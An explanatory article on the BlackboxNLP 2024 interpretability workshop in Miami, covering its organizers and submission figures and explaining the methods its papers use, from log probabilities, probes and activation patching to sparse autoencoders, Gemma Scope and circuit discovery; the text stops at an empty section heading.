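# BlackboxNLP 2024: the interpretability workshop at EMNLP in Miami

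## The workshop, its programme and the terms its papers use

BlackboxNLP is a yearly academic workshop on how neural language models work internally. Its full title is the Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP, where NLP stands for natural language processing, the computational study of human language. A neural network learns its behaviour from data and stores it in millions or billions of numerical weights, rather than following rules written by a programmer. A team can therefore build a model that answers questions well without being able to explain how it does so, which is why researchers call such a model a black box. Interpretability is the study of how these models produce their answers.

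The first workshop took place in November 2018, just after interpretability research had picked up in deep learning, NLP and computer vision, according to a timeline in Wiegreffe's (2024) slides for the seventh edition. The editions from 2023 to 2025 all ran alongside EMNLP, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, which is one of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In an early call for papers, the organizers of BlackboxNLP (2024) wrote that many recent improvements in NLP "have come at the cost of understanding of the systems". They invited methods from psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as well as machine learning.

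### Organizers, submissions and numbers

The seventh edition took place in Miami on Friday 15 November 2024. The proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2024) list six organizers: Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Aaron Mueller (Technion and Northeastern University), Najoung Kim (Boston University), Hanjie Chen (Rice University), Jaap Jumelet (University of Amsterdam) and Hosein Mohebbi (Tilburg University). Belinkov, Kim, Jumelet and Mohebbi had also organized the 2023 edition, and all but Jumelet stayed on for 2025. Google and Apple sponsored the event, as they had the year before.

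BlackboxNLP's *Last Call for Papers* (2024) allowed two kinds of submission. An archival paper reported completed, original and unpublished research in at most eight pages plus references. Review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not learn each other's names. Accepted papers entered the ACL Anthology, the society's public archive, and their authors could not publish them elsewhere. An extended abstract had two pages plus references and could describe unfinished work, or work that had appeared or was about to appear at another venue in 2024 or 2025. Abstracts did not have to be anonymous and were not included in the proceedings. The earlier call had accepted work from other venues only if those venues were outside NLP, but the last call dropped this restriction.

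The organizers received 91 submissions and accepted 35 full papers and 18 abstracts. Readers can compare this edition with the ones before and after it using the front matter of BlackboxNLP's *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2023) and BlackboxNLP (2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Singapore | Miami | Suzhou |
| Date | 7 December | 15 November | 9 November |
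| Submissions | 66 | 91 | 99 |
| Full papers accepted | 29 | 35 | 28 |
| Abstracts accepted | 17 | 18 | 26 |
| Shared-task papers | none | none | 3 |
| Papers with a talk | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Submissions grew by 38% from 2023 to 2024 and by 9% from 2024 to 2025. The organizers accepted about 70% of submissions in 2023 and about 58% in both 2024 and 2025. These rates are a poor measure of how hard it was to get a full paper accepted, because the front matter does not separate submissions of reviewed papers from those of abstracts. From 2024 to 2025, the number of accepted full papers fell from 35 to 28 although submissions rose, while accepted abstracts increased from 18 to 26. The 2025 edition also added a shared task, a competition in which several teams work on the same problem.

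### The day in Miami

The programme began at nine with a fifty-minute invited talk and two short talks on accepted papers, followed by ninety minutes of posters before lunch. The afternoon had a second invited talk, two more paper talks, another hour with the same posters, the awards and a panel. Miami had half as many paper talks as the 2023 workshop, which had eight, and an hour more for posters than that year's single ninety-minute session. Every archival paper had a poster, including the four also presented as talks.

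Two of those four talks presented work discussed in later sections. One was on Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal signals into simpler parts, and the other was on *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), an essay about the disputed meaning of that word. A third presented the paper that won the best paper award. In the fourth, *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, Stefan Arnold and two colleagues studied models that contain many sub-networks, or "experts", and a router that sends each token of text to a few of them. Earlier work had suggested that the router chooses experts mainly by the token's identity and position. According to the abstract (BlackboxNLP, 2024), Arnold and his colleagues traced the routing for pairs of texts with known degrees of similarity. In encoder layers, which process the input text,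 routing depended mainly on semantic associations, and context refined it. Routing in decoder layers, which produce the output, varied more and responded much less to context.

The posters covered many subjects besides large chatbots, including syllables in a speech recognizer, questions about charts, and small networks that learn the rules of a simulated decision process. In their BlackboxNLP paper, Danny Leybzon and Corentin Kervadec tracked when a language model memorizes passages word for word during training. The rate was high at the start and the very end, and lowest in the middle. Passages memorized early tended to stay memorized. They tentatively advised developers to place sensitive data in the middle of training.

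Jack Merullo of Brown University and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University gave the invited talks. The programme does not list the talks' titles or show which speaker had the morning slot and which the afternoon. Lakkaraju's curriculum vitae lists her keynote, also without a title. Neither speaker's own pages include a summary, so their research at the time is the only guide to what they may have discussed.

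Merullo was then a fourth-year doctoral student who built and used tools to study how language models carry out complex behaviours. In June 2024, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) had reported that two language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 160m, had trouble recalling an item from a list, and that their success depended heavily on the item's position. Nothing in the design of the network would lead one to expect this. The researchers traced part of the problem in GPT-2 to a three-dimensional region of its internal signals that indexes positions in a list and becomes crowded as the list grows. Intervening there often raised accuracy by more than 20%.

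Lakkaraju, an assistant professor of business and computer science, worked on whether people can trust the explanations that accompany a model's decisions. Two preprints with colleagues concern explanations that language models write themselves. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* is about the reasoning a model writes out before answering, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* is about the gap between explanations that read well and explanations that are faithful.

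The panel had fifty minutes at the end of the day. The programme does not name the panellists. Jindřich Libovický, who attended, wrote in *Notes from EMNLP 2024* (Libovicky, 2024) that one of their main themes was the difficulty of evaluation in interpretability. He took this to mean that the credibility of interpretability research is often in question. The organizers also included evaluation in their list of topics for 2024, asking "how do we know the explanation is faithful to the model?" The previous year's panel had discussed mechanistic interpretability (BlackboxNLP, 2023).

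### From a sentence to probabilities

Most of the papers study transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Pavlick (2024) introduces them with the unfinished sentence "Cats like to drink". A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. In Pavlick's example, "milk" ranks first, followed by "water" and "juice", and "bourbon" ranks much lower.

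To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*. Only differences between logits matter. If the logit of "milk" exceeds that of "water" by one, "milk" is about 2.7 times as probable. To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sentence and starts again.

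The same machinery assigns a probability to a sentence that somebody else wrote. The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each in view of the tokens before it. Because such products become tiny, researchers add up logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = Σₜ log P(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

### The best paper: plausibility from outputs alone

The award-winning paper uses only these quantities. Its authors are Carina Kauf, Emmanuele Chersoni, Alessandro Lenci, Evelina Fedorenko and Anna Ivanova. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University names all five as recipients in *Best Paper Award at the BlackboxNLP 2024 Workshop*. They wanted to know how best to measure whether a model distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. "The actor won the award" describes a more likely event than "the actor won the battle", and recognising this takes some general knowledge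 of the world.

A researcher can test a model on such a pair in two ways. The first is to compare the log probabilities of the two sentences. Here the sentences differ only in the last word, so this means comparing the probabilities of "award" and "battle" after "the actor won the". The second is to prompt the model, which means asking it the question in words and reading its answer. Prompting became the obvious choice with instruction-tuned models, which developers train further on requests and suitable responses. A base model has not had this extra training and only continues text.

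Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared log probabilities with direct questions in base and instruction-tuned models. Their first experiment used pairs of single sentences like the one about the actor. Log probabilities were the more reliable measure in both kinds of model, while direct questions without worked examples gave inconsistent and often poor results. Instruction tuning mostly left the log probabilities' sensitivity to plausibility unchanged, but sometimes reduced it.

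The second experiment put sentences into short scenarios, since plausibility depends on context. A victory in battle, for example, is much less strange in a story about an actor who leads an army on a film set. The researchers devised three measures of how far log probabilities shift with context, and compared the shifts with people's explicit judgments. In most cases the log probabilities shifted as expected.

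A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because the information may show in its probabilities but not in its reply. Another paper at the workshop gives a similar reason for caution about direct questions. Akshat Gupta, Xiaoyang Song and Gopala Anumanchipalli gave language models personality tests made for people, wording the instructions in three equivalent ways. According to their BlackboxNLP abstract, the three wordings led to very different personality scores for the same model.

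A talk at the main conference that week suggests one reason. According to Libovicky, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths explained some errors of language models by the prior probability of the answer, meaning how probable the answer is before the model sees the question:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) · P(answer)

A model may favour option "A" in a multiple-choice test because "A" has a high prior from the training data. Asking a model about plausibility exposes it to this kind of bias. Comparing log probabilities avoids the answer format, but the comparison is still affected by priors. A common word can have a higher probability than a rare one for reasons unrelated to plausibility, so the design of the sentence pairs matters a great deal.

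Kauf and colleagues' comparison also covers only basic prompting, so the result does not extend to prompts with worked examples or to later models that reason at length before they answer. The paper is best read as a defence of log probabilities as a measurement tool, and the evidence for that, from two experiments and two kinds of model, is good.

### Terms for the inside of a model

Correct outputs do not show how a model produced them, which is a reason to examine its internals. Mueller (2026), in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, lecture slides by one of the workshop's organizers, illustrates this with a program that labels film reviews. It correctly labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative. But it may use only a list of keywords: "great", "good" and "love" yield positive, "bad", "worst" and "hate" yield negative, and everything else counts as positive.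 Such a program would label "The plot was dull" positive. Two correct answers cannot rule this out, and a longer test can do so only if it happens to include sentences that the keyword list mislabels.

What researchers find there are activations, the numbers that a network computes at some internal point while it processes an input. Weights stay fixed after training; activations change with every sentence. In a transformer the most important ones form the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to:

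vector after the layer = vector before the layer + what the layer computes

Layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so a later layer can use what a much earlier one put there. Pavlick describes each layer's contribution as an intermediate update to the predicted next token, and compares reading the stream between layers to a "print statement", a line programmers insert to see what a program is doing partway through.

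A layer's feed-forward network adds information learned in training, presumably including what cats drink. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each head, the query and key weight matrices determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it carries over. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 numbers per token, but each head passes information through a bottleneck of 64, so it can read and write only a small part of the stream.

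Heads in different layers can work together through the stream. Merullo and colleagues studied this on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 small had found that certain heads detect the repetition of "John" and write a signal into the stream. Later heads, called inhibition heads, read that signal and write another. A "mover" head, which copies a name from the text to the output, then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

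Researchers often train a probe to find out what information an activation holds. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activation as input and predicts some property, such as whether a word is singular or plural. If it predicts well on new examples, the activation contains information about that property. Erfan Shams, Iona Gessinger and Julie Carson-Berndsen used probes to study the speech recognizer Whisper in their BlackboxNLP paper. They found general features of the parts of a syllable in its earlier layers, although nobody had taught the system about syllables.

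A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information the probe extracts. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and three colleagues trained 25 versions of a document-search model from different random starting points and measured how easily facts such as a person's gender or occupation could be extracted from their vectors. They report in their BlackboxNLP abstract that ease of extraction usually had little correlation with how well the models performed on search benchmarks. The models also showed gender bias, but the vectors did not cause it.

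To test whether a model uses information, and not only whether the information is present, researchers have to intervene. In an ablation, they remove or neutralise a component and see how the output changes. Merullo and colleagues split the weight matrix of each inhibition head into a sum of simple components, each of which can write along only one direction in the residual stream, and ablated one component by setting it to zero. They then measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", a score that runs from 1 to −1. Removing the single component with the strongest link to the mover head generally lowered the score by 7 to 14%, but for one of the four inhibition heads, changing that head alone had no strong effect.

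Ablation can also target whole stretches of a model. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, another BlackboxNLP paper, Amit Ben Artzy and Roy Schwartz replaced the activations of earlier tokens with random vectors, in four language models and on four tasks. Performance often dropped little when they did this in the last 30 to 50% of the layers, but doing it in earlier layers could reduce the model to guessing. The drawback of random vectors is that they destroy all the information at a point in the network and give later layers an input unlike anything from training.

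Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on two inputs, replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and measure the effect on the output. Ben Artzy and Schwartz gave their models the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and swapped the activation for "Italy" with one for "France". The answer was still "Rome" after a swap in the top third of the layers, but became "Paris" after a swap further down. The layers below that boundary had already collected what the model needed from the word "Italy", and the two researchers infer that a transformer first gathers information from earlier tokens and then mostly processes it in place. Checking only whether the answer changes is the crudest way to score a patch. Researchers can also measure the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" before and after the swap, which lets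 them detect an activation that pushes the model towards "Paris" without changing its answer.

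## Sparse autoencoders and how models represent concepts

Swapping the activation for "Italy" with the one for "France" can change a model's answer, which shows that the activation matters. But an activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the swap doesn't show which of them represent the country and which represent the grammar of the question. Early researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by the causal mechanisms inside it, hoped to interpret such lists one neuron at a time. A neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes. But neurons turned out to be active for many unrelated features of a text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), an announcement for a general audience.

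Researchers call this polysemanticity. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis, that superposition causes it. A layer has more features to represent than it has numbers, so each feature gets a direction, a fixed pattern across all the numbers, and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features occur together. In Google DeepMind's example, a model uses the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs for text about omelettes, but it probably doesn't use relativity for an omelette recipe.

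### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a language model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation **x** of *n* numbers into a list **f** of *M* units, where *M* is much larger than *n*. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those units:

**f** = σ(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec

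Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one direction. Apart from the constant **b**_dec, the rebuilt activation is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by the value of its unit. The function σ sets most units to zero. Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of active units)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many units, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct activations well from a dense mixture of units that would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

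Early SAEs used a different penalty, the sum of the units' values. It makes the SAE sparse, but it also pushes the values of active units below what they should be. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper behind the announcement, counted active units instead and used a rule called JumpReLU for σ:

JumpReLU(*z*) = *z* if *z* > θ, and 0 otherwise

Each unit has its own threshold θ, learned in training. The threshold determines whether a feature counts as present, and a value above it keeps its full strength. But a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the number of features present, so ordinary training gives no signal about which way to move it. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained the thresholds with approximate gradients.

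In a toy example, activations have two numbers and an SAE has three units, which a researcher has labelled "drink", "animal" and "France". The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the constants are zero and every threshold is 0.5. For the activation (2, 0.3), the raw value of "France" is 2 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × (−0.8) = −1.44.

| Unit | Direction | Raw value | After JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
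| drink | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| animal | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| France | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.44 | 0 |

Only "drink" is active, so the decoder returns (2, 0) and the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.19. Keeping "animal" active as well would rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty for two active units would bring the loss to 0.2, so training slightly favours leaving it out. With λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.14 without "animal" and 0.10 with it, so training favours keeping it.

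The example also shows why the neurons are hard to read. "France" at strength 2 produces the activation (−1.2, −1.6), so it changes both neurons, and the first neuron also responds to "drink".

The features an SAE finds thus depend partly on a setting that somebody chose. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that introduced the method, reports that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly as the penalty varied. If activations had one correct decomposition, one might expect the trade-off curve to bend at that point. The lack of a bend is some evidence against a single correct decomposition, though the paper notes that confirming this would take many more experiments.

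The labels for an SAE's features also come from people, or from another language model. An SAE is trained without a list of features to find, so researchers read the texts in which a unit is active and guess what they have in common. One unit in DeepMind's collection was active on words inside idioms, such as "nail" in "hit the nail on the head".

### Gemma Scope

SAEs take a lot of computation to train because they are wide. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) calculate that an SAE with 131,072 units for a single layer of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about a billion parameters. Before Gemma Scope, work on modern models normally covered one layer, and some of the largest SAEs were trained on proprietary models that outsiders could not study.

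Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. In the two smaller models, they trained SAEs at every layer on the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward network, and the residual stream after both.

| Gemma 2 model | Layers covered | Places | Main SAE sizes (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | all 26 | all three | 16,384 and 65,536 |
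| 9B, base | all 42 | all three | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| 27B, base | 3 of 46 | residual stream | 131,072 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | 3 of 42 | residual stream | 16,384 and 131,072 |

The first two rows alone account for 408 SAEs, and a few selected layers also have versions with up to about a million units. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million units in total, though many of the units probably overlap. Counting versions with different degrees of sparsity, there are over 2,000 SAEs. Training them took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk.

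Few universities could have paid to train these SAEs. Downloading a finished SAE and running text through it costs far less, so releasing the weights mattered more than any single result in the paper. Covering every layer also lets researchers follow a feature through the whole model, which they need to do to trace circuits, the subnetworks behind particular behaviours.

Lieberum and colleagues judged the SAEs mainly by how many units are active on an average token and how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. They also measured the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses. Neuronpedia, the site that hosts the interactive demo, lists such values on its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* for one SAE with 16,384 units, on the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2B model. About 80 units (0.5%) are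 active per token, and the reconstruction captures 75% of the variance. Using the reconstruction raises the model's average loss per token, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, from 2.94 to 3.05. That is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct token by about a tenth. Ablating the activation raises the loss to 12.44.

A quarter of the variance is missing, but most of the information the model needs for prediction remains. The missing part may contain features that matter only rarely and hardly affect an average over ordinary text, so it is not necessarily noise.

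The new rule improved reconstruction, but human raters found the units of JumpReLU SAEs only about as interpretable as those of two rival designs. SAEs trained on the base 9B model worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version. Performance was worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament texts, perhaps because the training text was mostly English. Wider SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately, but some of their extra units split a broad feature into narrower ones rather than representing new ones. Lieberum and colleagues said that the field had no agreed measure of SAE quality.

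Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes the collection's successor, Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models. It adds transcoders, which approximate how a component transforms its input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs an activation.

### Starting from a neighbouring layer

Researchers who want to study a model that Gemma Scope doesn't cover still have to train their own SAEs. Ghilardi and colleagues looked for a way to train a full set with less compute. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so an SAE for one layer might be a good starting point for the next. They tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. Each SAE had eight times that many units.

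They first trained one SAE per layer from scratch on a billion tokens. An SAE moved to an adjacent layer without further training worked only partly. They then started each SAE from its neighbour's weights and trained it on another 100 to 500 million tokens of activations from the new layer. With 100 million tokens, this closed at least 80% of the gap between the unadapted neighbour and an SAE trained for that layer in ten of the eleven layers, whichever neighbour they started from. The exception in each case was in the middle of the model, where the neighbour's SAE was already nearly as good.

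In practice, one would train every second layer from scratch and adapt the rest. This takes 6.6 billion tokens instead of 12 billion with short adaptation, a saving of 45%, or 9 billion with long adaptation, a saving of 25%. The paper also reports reductions of 42% and 46% in training steps, but these do not quite match the token counts, so 25 to 45% is the safer estimate.

On three standard language tasks, small sets of units from the adapted SAEs accounted for the model's behaviour at least as well as units from the originals. In samples of 32 units per SAE, human annotators judged similar shares of both kinds interpretable. But many units in an adapted SAE, especially the easiest to interpret, were copies of units in the SAE it started from. Ghilardi and colleagues call this feature transfer and warn that it may keep the new SAE from finding features specific to its layer. This is a serious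 limitation for studying how layers differ, since some of the similarity between two SAEs would come from adapting one from the other.

In a follow-up, *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE for a whole group of similar layers. This reduced computation by 42.5% on Pythia-160M and 53.7% on the larger Pythia-1B.

### What later tests found

By 2025, researchers were asking whether SAEs helped with anything beyond reconstructing activations. That year, Adam Karvonen and colleagues published SAEBench, which tests SAEs on several practical tasks. Their main finding was that SAEs with better reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably do better on these tasks, which casts doubt on the measures that most 2024 papers relied on.

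Neuronpedia lists SAEBench results for the layer-12 SAE described above. One test trains classifiers to recognise properties such as the topic of a news story or the language of a text. A classifier given only the best SAE unit is right 76% of the time, against 65% for one given only the best number in the original activation. With the best five of each, the figures are 88% and 78%, and with all of them, 96% and 95%. The SAE gathers information about a concept into fewer places, which helps a person looking for it but hardly helps a classifier that has access to the whole activation.

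Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, published negative results on SAEs in March 2025. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Probes on SAE units did worse than simple probes on the raw activations when the requests differed from the training examples.

SAEs have had a similar record in steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, discusses a benchmark for steering a model to answer in a chosen language. A steering direction computed as the difference between two averages scored 84.5 when it used raw activations and 42.3 when it used SAE units. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

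Part of the trouble is how people choose units. Dana Arad and two of the 2024 workshop's organizers, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, showed in 2025 that a unit can respond to a concept in the input without having much effect on the output. When they discarded units with little effect, SAE steering became two to three times as good, and competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Earlier comparisons therefore probably underestimated how well SAEs work for steering.

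The SAE's own errors can also confuse tests of what a unit does. In the toy example, a researcher might double "drink" from 2 to 4 and pass the decoder's output, (4, 0), to the rest of the model. That edit also deletes the 0.3 that the SAE had failed to rebuild, so any change in the model's answer could come from the deletion. To avoid this, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe adding only the change to the original activation, which gives (4, 0.3).

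A more basic worry about the labels is that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. The survey cites an experiment that trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In several settings, the units of these SAEs got overall interpretability scores similar to those from trained models.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe when a researcher can already name the property of interest. For steering, they recommend comparing SAEs against directions taken straight from the activations. An SAE is more worthwhile for exploring a model without a fixed question, or for asking many questions with one set of features. This seems to be the right reading of the evidence, and it leaves SAEs with a smaller role than many people hoped for in 2024, when Lieberum and colleagues listed detecting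 hallucinations and preventing deception among the possible applications.

Researchers have also returned to single neurons as an alternative. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest that neurons or attention heads may be the right unit to study when testing a hypothesis about one particular computation. They cite *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), in which Aryaman Arora and three colleagues argue that the circuits behind a model's behaviour involve relatively few neurons. If so, researchers may be able to trace some circuits without training an SAE first.

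### Sentiment as a direction

An SAE reconstructs activations by adding up directions, so it can succeed only to the extent that models represent concepts as directions. The linear representation hypothesis is that they do. The weak form is that networks encode many concepts as directions in activation space, and the strong form is that they encode concepts only this way.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. In a range of models they found a single direction that mostly captured it, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. They then intervened to see whether the models used this direction. In the simplest version of such an ablation, one subtracts from each activation **x** the part that lies along the direction **d**,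 a vector of length one:

**x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **d**) **d**

Everything at right angles to **d** stays as it was, so this is much more selective than replacing the activation with random numbers.

The workshop version of the paper reports the result on sentences from film reviews, all of which the model classified correctly before the ablation. According to the BlackboxNLP abstract, removing the direction at every token cut accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing the direction only at commas cut accuracy to 82%, a drop nearly half as large.

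Tigges and colleagues conclude that models also summarise the sentiment of the preceding words at neutral places, such as punctuation and names, and that later steps use these summaries. Examining only words like "wonderful" and "dreadful" would therefore miss much of the mechanism.

This is strong evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis, because it comes from interventions as well as from reading activations. It does not show that the model represents sentiment with only one direction, and accuracy was still 12 points above chance after the ablation. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of texts that describe the same event in positive and negative terms to examine whether the way a text expresses sentiment changes the representation beyond the shared direction.

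### A network that stores order by size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, a paper from the same workshop, presents a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps all its memory in one vector of fixed size, so to repeat the sequence it has to store both the tokens and their order in that vector.

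A network that followed the strong hypothesis would reserve separate directions for each position. The smallest networks instead gave each position its own order of magnitude. A simplified version with three tokens looks like this:

memory = 1 × **v**(first token) + 0.1 × **v**(second token) + 0.01 × **v**(third token)

Here **v** gives each token the same direction wherever it occurs, and only the scale marks its position, just as a digit's place determines its value in 314. No separate region of the space holds the third token alone, so to read it, one must first identify the two larger terms and subtract them. Csordás and colleagues confirmed the scheme by learning the scaling factor for each position and using it to predict and replace individual tokens in the memory.

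The strong form claims that networks encode concepts only as directions, so one clear exception is enough to refute it. That exception doesn't contradict the weak form, which the sentiment result supports. The two papers are compatible, and Atticus Geiger is an author of both. Csordás and colleagues also found linear representations in their larger recurrent networks, which suggests that networks may encode by magnitude when they have little capacity.

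This experiment does not show whether transformers do anything similar. A transformer keeps a vector for every token and can access each of them through attention, so it has less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector. The best-known departures from single directions in transformers are milder. Lieberum and colleagues mention circular features, which need two or more directions, and distinguish them from truly non-linear features, which they list as an open problem. The experiment does point to a limitation of SAEs with a threshold, which discard small values, because in a code like this one small values represent some of the tokens.

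### Predicting hallucination before the answer

Information read from activations can be useful even when nobody knows how the model encodes it. Ziwei Ji and six colleagues studied whether a language model's activations can be used to predict, before it starts writing, that it is likely to hallucinate, or state something false or unfounded. They tested this on 15 kinds of text-generation task and more than 700 datasets. According to their BlackboxNLP abstract, a probe on the activations for the question estimated the risk with an average accuracy of 84.32%. The activations also indicated whether the model had seen the question in training.

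A system could use such a probe to decide when to decline a question or look up the answer first. Whether the figure is impressive depends on how often the models hallucinate. If they did so on 80% of questions, a probe that always predicted hallucination would score 80%.

Ji and colleagues compare the result to people's awareness of what they do not know, but a probe cannot show that much. The probe may have learned to recognise rare topics or difficult kinds of question, which tend to go with hallucination, and not the model's own estimate of what it knows. Testing the probe on new topics, and on easy and hard questions about the same topic, would help to distinguish these two explanations. Even if it passed, it would not show whether the model uses the information when it answers, which is a limit of any probe.

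## Circuits and causal interventions

To find which parts of a model use a piece of information to produce an answer, researchers look for a circuit, a subnetwork that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and feed-forward networks. An edge runs from one node to any later node that reads its output from the residual stream. In the circuit for the sentence about John, Mary and the drink, an edge runs from an inhibition head to the mover head that copies "Mary".

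### Testing one edge at a time

*Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024), a set of course notes, describes the search for a circuit in three steps. Researchers first choose a task, a set of prompts and a measure of success, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". They then decide how finely to divide the model, for example into whole heads or parts of heads. Finally, they use activation patching to find which edges matter, and discard the rest.

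Early teams did the last step by hand. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated it in 2023 with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC runs the model on a clean prompt but replaces one edge's activation with the one it would have on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name. If the measure of success changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge and goes on to the next.

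Every test takes another run of the model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward networks, and there are more than 11,000 pairs of these components in which one can feed the other. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, report that ACDC often needs hours to find a circuit. According to *AtP* (2024), a full sweep of activation patching can take millions or billions of runs for the largest models.

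### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching replaces these separate tests with an estimate. Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating the model's output as if it changed in a straight line when an activation changes. The slope of that line is the gradient, which the software used to train neural networks already computes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which appeared at the 2024 workshop, applied the idea to edges:

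estimated effect = (*e*_corrupted − *e*_clean) · ∂*L*/∂*e*

Here *e*_clean and *e*_corrupted are the vectors an edge carries on the two prompts, and ∂*L*/∂*e* is the gradient of the output measure *L* on the clean prompt. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the vectors. One backward pass gives all the gradients, because a node's input is the sum of its incoming edges. A small change in any of these edges has the same effect as an equal change in the input, so they all share one gradient. Syed and colleagues average the size of the estimate over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges and keep the top *k*. They call this edge attribution patching (EAP).

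The estimate is accurate where the response is nearly linear. In the toy example below, each edge carries a single number, and *L* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". On the clean prompt, *L* is 3.

| Edge | Output measure *L* | Clean → corrupted | Slope at clean value | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 + 2*a* + 0.1*a*² | 1 → 0 | 2.2 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
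| B | 3*b* up to *b* = 1, then 3 | 2 → 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| C | 3 + *c* − 0.4*c*² | 0 → 2 | 1 | +2.0 | +0.4 |

The estimate for edge A is within 5% of the true value. Edge B matters most of the three, but its estimate is zero because *L* is flat at the clean value. The estimate for edge C is five times too large because *L* starts steep but soon flattens.

### How well edge attribution patching finds circuits

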